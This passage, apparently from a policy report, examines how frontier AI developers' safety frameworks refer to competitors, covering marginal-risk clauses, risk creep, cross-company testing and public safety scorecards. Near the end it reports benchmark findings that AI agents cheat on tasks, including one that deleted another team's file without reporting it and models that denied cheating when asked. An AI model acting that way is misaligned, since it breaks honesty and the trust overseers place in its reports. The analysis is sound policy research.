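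These results do not show which company was safer overall. The comparison was not entirely fair, because each company knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them. But the tests recorded how models behaved, which is closer to an outcome measure than a list of safety procedures, and a competitor ran them, so neither company was simply vouching for itself.

A competitor is not an ideal inspector, however. Each company had a commercial reason to make its rival look bad, but also a reason to be polite, because the rival was about to publish results about it too. If such tests became routine, politeness could turn into an understanding that neither company would look too hard for problems.

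There is little public evidence that either company changed its practices as a result. When the findings came out in August, OpenAI noted that its new model, GPT-5, had improved in several of the areas tested, including resistance to misuse. But OpenAI released GPT-5 only weeks after the tests, so most of the work on it must have come earlier. The exercise may have influenced later models, but developers have so many other reasons to improve them that its effect would be hard to detect.

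A more basic limitation, Felstead notes, is that the companies tested only models that were already public. Finding a serious flaw could embarrass the developer, but it would come too late to delay the release. Testing unreleased models would do more to prevent harm, but competitors have more commercial and legal reasons to avoid it, because it would show a rival what the next product can do and perhaps when it will arrive.

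Outside evaluators could get around part of this problem. In September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators. An evaluator working inside both companies could test their unreleased models without showing either company's model to the other. It could tell each company whether the other had completed an agreed set of tests, but not the scores or launch dates.

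## Safety frameworks that refer to competitors

Several AI developers' safety frameworks state how a rival's conduct could change the developer's own safeguards. Some provisions let a company do less if a rival does less, and others commit it to do more if its rivals do. Anthropic calls a promise that depends on what other developers do a "competitor-contingent commitment".

When a safety framework permits a developer to do less, the permission is usually based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. A model that helps people make biological weapons may add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI, but very little compared with a world where a competitor already sells a similar model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted 13 organisations with safety frameworks, at least six of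 which referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

### From an emergency exception to two lists

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original policy of September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy allowed a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

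In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception from bad actors to any rival that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because the risk it added would be small. In return it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still contained the clause. The company summarised that policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

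Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the rule and its exception with two lists. The first contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever its rivals do, and the second contains its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. *Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, keeps both lists. Three of its four capability thresholds show how the lists differ.

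| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
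| Stand in for the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting threats | A similar argument that also covers well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Automate AI research | Ambitious security projects, full records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review | A strong argument that covers groups backed by leading states, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

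The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the industry grows with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation for basic weapons help, but does not guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for new weapons, and for automated research it expects only to lead the industry.

An appendix on competitors describes three situations in which Anthropic promises more:

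- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". It will delay until it can.
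- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms normally combine to give a ninefold improvement over some period, and doubled progress would give an 81-fold improvement in the same period. The company revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision excludes a case in which AI only keeps progress from slowing.

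The appendix also leaves out what is probably the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would then have its own plans to follow, but it has not promised to delay. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover.

However, if Anthropic uses competitors to justify going ahead, it must explain itself in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but continues partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it did to promote regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

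### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. The company added one in April 2025, in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

- can "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done;
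- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, but a less conspicuous passage may matter more. Under that passage, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. None of the four conditions applies to this step. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

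This version still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, although in August it said it would develop the framework further.

Google DeepMind has changed its wording more often. Its first framework, in May 2024, did not mention marginal risk relative to competitors. In February 2025 it wrote that adopting its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025, but its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) still allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than other public models with weaker security.

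Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) still refers to competitors in several places. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also accept a level of security that matches what other developers apply to comparable models. The framework does not list rivals' models as a consideration for judging the deployment safeguards on models that could automate AI research.

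| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a careless rival permits | Falling short of its industry recommendations | Lowering safeguards in the same area | Accepting more misuse risk, or weaker security |
| Must the company stay safer than the rival? | No, but it must follow its own plans | Yes | No |
| Must it tell the public? | Yes, in a Risk Report | Yes, if it lowers its requirements | No |
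| Does it promise to match careful rivals? | Yes, in some situations | No | No |

Meta's framework treats a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available, and Microsoft includes models that anyone can download.

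### Copying the rules and the exceptions

Safety frameworks spread quickly after Anthropic published the first one. OpenAI followed before the end of 2023. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to adopt one, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That was eight months after Anthropic, somewhat longer than Anthropic's phrase "within a few months" suggests. By October 2025, developers with frameworks included Naver in South Korea and Shanghai AI Lab in China.

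Anthropic also says that some companies built filters similar to its own to block requests for help with biological weapons. If so, imitation changed products as well as documents. But Anthropic does not name the companies, and a developer has good reasons to block such requests even without a competitor's example.

References to competitors spread even faster than the frameworks had. After Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025 that at least hinted at the same idea, and OpenAI added its clause in April. OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's quite closely. Both allow the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equal ones, but require a public acknowledgement.

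The companies could have arrived at the same exception separately rather than by copying one another, since they faced the same competition. These were also the first frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and governments had been pressing companies to write them. Still, when a respected company publishes its framework, rivals can see the exceptions it allows itself as well as the rules it follows. Once one company had published such an exception, a company that might have hesitated to be the first could write its own.

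### Restraint without invoking a rival

No company appears to have publicly used one of these clauses to lower its safeguards. In both February and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down since then. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It did this because it had found early evidence that its Astra model might have a critical level of hacking ability, and in response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The new monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI did not mention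 what its rivals were doing.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. It could have argued that rivals' models already posed similar dangers, but instead it said it had significantly strengthened its protections.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. These decisions are evidence against the idea that adopting a clause about competitors soon makes a company less cautious. They do not show whether the companies would have paused sooner, or for longer, under their older policies.

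OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any use of its clause, so the lack of an announcement suggests that the company has not used it. Google DeepMind has made no such promise, so rivals' weak safeguards could have influenced its decisions without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Why a careful company might refuse to stop alone

Companies defend these clauses with two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first, which OpenAI makes and Anthropic made in 2024, is that strict safeguards achieve little when a dangerous model is already available elsewhere. This argument supports weaker safeguards.

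The other argument is that if a careful company pauses alone, a careless one may take the lead. Anthropic now relies mainly on this argument, saying that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. This supports staying in the race, but it does not justify dropping a safeguard that takes little time, such as a filter on weapons questions, because removing the filter would do almost nothing to keep the company ahead.

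Whether a careful company reduces risk by staying in the race depends on how much it influences its rivals. Suppose the rest of the industry would pose a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if the careful company stopped, and the company would add 1 percentage point by continuing. Continuing lowers the total only if the company's research, example and political influence bring the others' risk below 4 per cent. If its presence makes rivals hurry instead, continuing raises their risk as well as adding the company's own. Nobody has measured this influence, and a company in the race has a reason to overestimate it.

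Anthropic also gave practical reasons for its change in February. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain results persuaded few of them. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness.

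Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that promised to reach that level before going further would in effect be promising to stop. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

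Anthropic's critics were not persuaded. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 before the company's planned stock market listing, accuses it of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories include Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed too. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded a rival developer, xAI.

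The February change can fairly be described as a weakening, since Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own when it cannot meet the standard it thinks necessary. It was not a quiet change, because the company published a long explanation the same day. It is less clear how much the old promise was worth, since Anthropic had allowed itself since October 2024 to lower its safeguards in roughly the circumstances it now describes. With the new policy, the company may be more honest about what it would do under pressure. But an employee or a journalist could have held Anthropic to the old promise more easily than to a recommendation.

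### Three judgements about a rival

A company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival has to judge the rival's capability, then the rival's safeguards, and then the effect on total risk. Williams and colleagues think it could easily get any of these wrong.

A company may overestimate what a rival's model can do. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. A company often has to judge a rival's model from published results, which may come from different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities. If it believes the exaggeration, it will weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist, much as the United States built missiles to match a stockpile that the Soviet Union had greatly exaggerated.

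It may also underestimate the rival's safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and others are hard to see from outside, such as precautions taken before release that don't show in the model's answers. Two companies can also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone a rival's.

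Even a correct judgement on both points does not settle whether total risk will rise. The answer depends on the kind of harm.

Lowering safeguards against misuse makes no difference only if people who want to cause harm know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Some attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use the most famous one. Switching is often easy, but running a downloaded model can take equipment and skill. The third condition is the least likely to hold, because an attacker can use each model for what it does best.

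The harm from accidents grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a small company has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them with bad medical advice, while a large company has 100 million users and harms one in a million. Each harms 100 people. If the large company lowered its safeguards to the small one's level, it could truthfully say that its model was no more dangerous than one already on sale, but it would harm 1,000 people, and the total would rise from 200 to 1,100.

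The risks of losing control of separate AI models add up almost completely. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent with two such models and nearly 6 per cent with six. Models that escaped might also make one another more dangerous. This supports Google DeepMind's decision not to list rivals' models among its considerations for deploying models that could automate AI research.

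A company with an 80 per cent chance of getting each of the three judgements right, independently of the others, would get all three right only about half the time. In practice its errors would probably be biased in the same direction, because a company under commercial pressure wants to conclude that its rivals are careless and that its own safeguards are more than adequate.

### Ten small steps

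Standards could erode even if companies judged everything correctly. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, when one careless developer triggers the clauses of several others at once, or gradually, when each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody adds up the total.

No framework puts a number on a small increase, but an invented one shows how the gradual version works. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each may exceed the risk of the riskiest rival by 10 per cent. If the first rival's model has a risk of 1, the next release may have a risk of 1.1, the one after that 1.21, and so on:

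permitted risk after n releases = 1.1ⁿ

If each release may carry 10 per cent more risk than the one before, the permitted risk rises to about 1.6 times its starting level after five releases, 2.6 times after ten and 6.7 times after 20. Every company could still show that it had added only 10 per cent. If each release were instead limited to 10 per cent above the original level, the permitted risk would never exceed 1.1 times that level.

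OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer should prevent this kind of growth, since a company that always stays safer than its riskiest rival cannot raise the maximum risk. But the condition does not prevent a sudden drop in one company's standards. If a careful company's model has a risk of 1 and a careless rival's has a risk of 5, the condition alone would let the careful company raise its risk to just under 5. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on its separate condition that total risk must not rise meaningfully.

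The condition also works only if companies judge one another accurately. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models under this condition, and each overestimates the risk of the other's latest model by 20 per cent. If each keeps its own model's risk 5 per cent below its estimate, each new model is actually 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 times as risky as the one before. After ten releases the risk is about 3.7 times where it started, although each company believes it has been the safer one throughout.

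### Before AI, or after everyone else's

How much risk a model appears to add depends on what the company compares it with. Suppose a small group has a 1 per cent chance of making a biological weapon without AI, a 3 per cent chance with the riskiest model already on sale, and a 3.2 per cent chance with a new model. The new model adds 2.2 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 0.2 points compared with the riskiest model already on sale. Once the new model is on sale, 3.2 per cent becomes the baseline for the next company.

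A baseline from before AI does not change when rivals release new models. Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds count extra harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI", although the company also considers rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Developers can also compare a model with human experts or with their own previous model. The previous model changes with every release, so risk can grow gradually, just as it can when the baseline is a rival's model.

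A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. It can require a company to guard against something that anyone can already do with a rival's product, which costs money and may protect nobody. It also becomes harder to measure as fewer people work without AI. A company deciding on a single release has good reason to ask what that release would change, but if every company asks only that question, nobody is responsible for the combined effect of their releases.

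Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where the dust from any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without the dust from its mine, but some courts would still hold all five operators liable. A developer that removes a safeguard could find it even harder to defend itself, because having installed the safeguard shows that the developer knew about the risk.

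Other industries use marginal risk, but rarely in this way. A principle in European transport regulation requires new systems to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A clause about careless competitors instead compares a developer with the weakest current practice. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. Biology laboratories sometimes reason that one more group working with a common virus adds little risk, but they do so under strict government oversight.

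AI regulation is not yet clear on whether developers may judge their models' risks relative to those of other models. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers seems to allow them to compare security risks with those of models that anyone can download, but Williams and colleagues could not tell whether the same applies to other safety risks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the six companies whose clauses the brief examines, has warned that judging models by marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

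### Promises that could raise standards

Promises that depend on rivals can also raise standards. If every release had to be 10 per cent less risky than the safest rival's, the permitted risk would fall to about a third of its starting level after ten releases. Anthropic has promised only to match its competitors. If every developer made the same promise, they would all rise to the level of the best and stay there until one of them had a reason to go further.

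Two developers that each promise to be careful if the other is could also both keep their promises without either being careful. This is the bad outcome of the assurance game, and someone has to move first to escape it. Anthropic's list of things it will do regardless of rivals helps because it gives others something to match. Its promise to adopt better safeguards that cost it no more than they cost a competitor is probably the easiest to keep. Firms in older industries also copied practices most readily when doing so was cheap or profitable.

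Transparency affects the two kinds of clause in opposite ways. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it can confirm that a rival is careless, so without that confirmation its safeguards should stay in place. Anthropic promises to match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, so without that evidence the promise does not apply. Showing developers more of one another's safety work could therefore raise standards through promises like Anthropic's if most developers are careful, but it could also allow others to lower their safeguards if one is plainly careless.

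For the upward kind to work, companies would need better evidence about one another than they have now:

- It would have to cover every relevant competitor. One secretive developer is enough to prevent Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals from taking effect.
- It would have to cover unreleased models, because the promise refers to models that competitors "will soon develop".
- It would have to show how well safeguards work, for instance how long skilled testers need to get past them, and not only that they exist.
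- It would have to come from someone other than the company concerned.

Anthropic's own arrangements provide some outside checking. The company must have an outside expert review a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost all the information and may publish their criticisms. Anthropic calls this an experiment and has so far been running pilots. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

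Such a review gives competitors information about Anthropic without giving Anthropic any about them. If every frontier developer accepted similar reviews under a common standard, each could learn whether the others had passed, without seeing their secrets. The companies would also need to avoid turning their separate promises into an agreement to delay, which competition law might forbid. For now, Anthropic admits that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to know whether its conditions apply and will have to use its best judgement.

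## Public scorecards and disclosure laws for AI developers

Outside researchers have scored AI developers often enough to give some idea of whether the gap between careful and careless companies is closing. The scorecards measure disclosure (what a company tells the public), written policy (what it promises to do), and behaviour (how its models act when tested). A company can do well on one measure and badly on another, so developers with similar policies may not be equally safe.

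### What companies disclose

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on risks. Seven signed in July and eight in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

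The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The strongest area was watermarking, at 92 per cent, but that figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically.

A company can score zero because it disclosed nothing, not because it is careless. Publishing too much about security could also help thieves. But each security indicator was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

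Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average (69 per cent) than those that signed in September (45 per cent). However, the July group included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74 per cent. The only other company in the group, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large frontier company. The researchers did not score companies' practices from before the commitments, so their results cannot show whether signing changed them.

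The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their most important models, including the training data, risks and effects on society. Its researchers, most of them at American universities, have published three editions. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025.

The rise in 2024 is some of the best evidence that a scorecard can change what companies disclose. For the first time, the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, and each developer revealed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. These new disclosures, which the companies made because they were about to be graded, accounted for most of the improvement.

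The improvement did not last. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Part of the drop in the average reflects changes to the index, which in 2025 used revised criteria and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. But the new companies do not explain the whole drop. Even if all four had scored 14, the lowest score that year, the other nine would have averaged about 52, still below the 2024 average.

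Among the six companies that appear in every edition of the index, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Some of the decline in disclosure is also visible without the index. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late, which drew questions from British lawmakers.

The 2025 scores show no sign of convergence either. Companies fell into three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide pressures.

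### What companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 20 companies had promised, at or after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who is in charge. The scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

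The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of any developer on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding which risks are acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

This is a fairly direct test of whether firms learn from one another. The frameworks are public, so any developer can read its rivals' best ideas and copy them for free. Yet the median company scored only a third of what it could have scored by doing so. The gap is widest on governance, even though better governance needs no scientific breakthrough. A company can appoint an executive to take charge of risk or let internal auditors check its decisions, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero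 on internal audit. These measures limit what managers can do, which may be why managers haven't copied them.

Stelling and colleagues mainly checked whether a commitment appeared in the document, not whether the company kept it or whether it was any good, so the scores do not show how safe the companies are. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. But they found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, and that important promises often contained phrases such as "may consider".

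### How models behave

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests of AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that testers give each of about 20 models 25 scenarios and repeat every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them.

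The table gives some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's Ukrainian summary (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

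OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and both score well on most policy scorecards. xAI scores badly on those, and its model cheated often, so the policy documents are some guide to how models behave. But Google DeepMind applies one safety framework to all its models, and the worst of its models in the table cheated nearly eight times as often as the best, a difference that a single company grade would hide. Developers graded on their most important model could also neglect the others, much as some New York heart surgeons avoided the sickest patients.

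A model that rarely cheats in these scenarios may still cheat elsewhere. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

The tracker is too new to show whether the developers' models are becoming more alike. If Gray Swan keeps the scenarios the same, later editions could provide the missing outcome measure. Cheating is only one kind of behaviour, though, and a model that rarely cheats might still help someone build a weapon.

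### Four editions of one index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, gives each AI company a single grade that combines disclosure, policy and behaviour. The *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies and 42 indicators. The summer 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered seven companies and 33 indicators, and the winter 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies and 35 indicators. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators.

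The institute's staff gather public documents, test results and companies' answers to a survey. A panel of six to eight outside experts then grades each company in six areas, and the overall grade is the average of those grades. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
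|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
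| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| **Average of the top three minus average of the rest** | 0.83 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| **The same gap for the six companies in every edition** | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

The gap between the top three companies and the rest has nearly doubled. This is partly because newly added companies scored low, but the gap also grew by about two thirds among the six companies in every edition. The average score of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose from 1.67 to 2.32, while that of Meta, Z.ai and xAI rose only from 0.84 to 0.95. The lowest score among the six was 0.65 in both December 2024 (Meta) and July 2026 (xAI).

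Free-riding would produce this pattern, but we would also see it if the weaker companies had less money for safety or did not care about their grades. Meta, which is outside the top three, doubled its score over the period. The gap between first and third place also narrowed slightly, from 0.81 to 0.65.

Whistleblowing policies offer a more specific test, because the institute named a company for the others to copy. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, and the institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. A year later only Anthropic had done so, though Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. California's new law, which protects employees who report serious risks, may partly explain Anthropic's change.

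The six areas also allow a rough comparison of disclosure, policy and behaviour. The numbers below are averages of the July 2026 letter grades, converted to points.

| Area of the index | Closest to | Top three | Other six | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Disclosure | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Safety frameworks | Written policy | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Current harms | Behaviour | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |

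Shielding would make companies look alike on paper while their models behaved differently. Instead, the companies here differ most in what they disclose. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud disclose little but got a C- for current harms, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This comparison is only suggestive, because the current-harms grade also covers matters such as privacy and military contracts. Still, the laggards do not yet look like the leaders on paper, so an outsider can tell them apart.

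A developer can also earn a better grade for its written policy while promising less. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally during that period. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause.

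### Who grades the graders

A company that dislikes its grade can reasonably question the people who gave it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that prominent members of its panel share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another gives companies credit for completing the institute's survey. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have little reason to accept either as a measure of safety.

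Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises companies with open models such as its own, which anyone can download. It also sees a danger in a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral argues that its customers can add whatever safeguards they need. Some business customers do use the models this way, but the argument does not address misuse, since someone who wants to do harm can download the same model and leave the safeguards out.

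Chinese companies are hard to compare with American ones for a different reason. In July 2025 the institute conceded that its indicators rewarded self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese business, and that Chinese companies were already regulated. In the next edition, reviewers gave credit for some practices that Chinese law requires. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in that edition, then fell to 0.47 in the following one.

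DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points and fell again within a year, probably without a matching change in its practices. The rise was as large as the top three companies' whole improvement since 2024, which suggests that small differences between editions mean very little. Scores can shift because the panel's membership changes, reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit, and the institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military work. The growing gap between the leaders and the rest is more credible than a change in any one company's score, because it has lasted through three changes of criteria.

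The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify the claims of the companies it grades and has to assume that their official reports are true. A company that exaggerates what it does could get a better grade than an honest rival. The institute also cannot assess some important practices at all, such as spending on the security of model weights.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half had taken part. This is weak evidence of influence. Five companies completed the survey in each of the last two editions; Meta joined and xAI dropped out between them.

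### What the law adds

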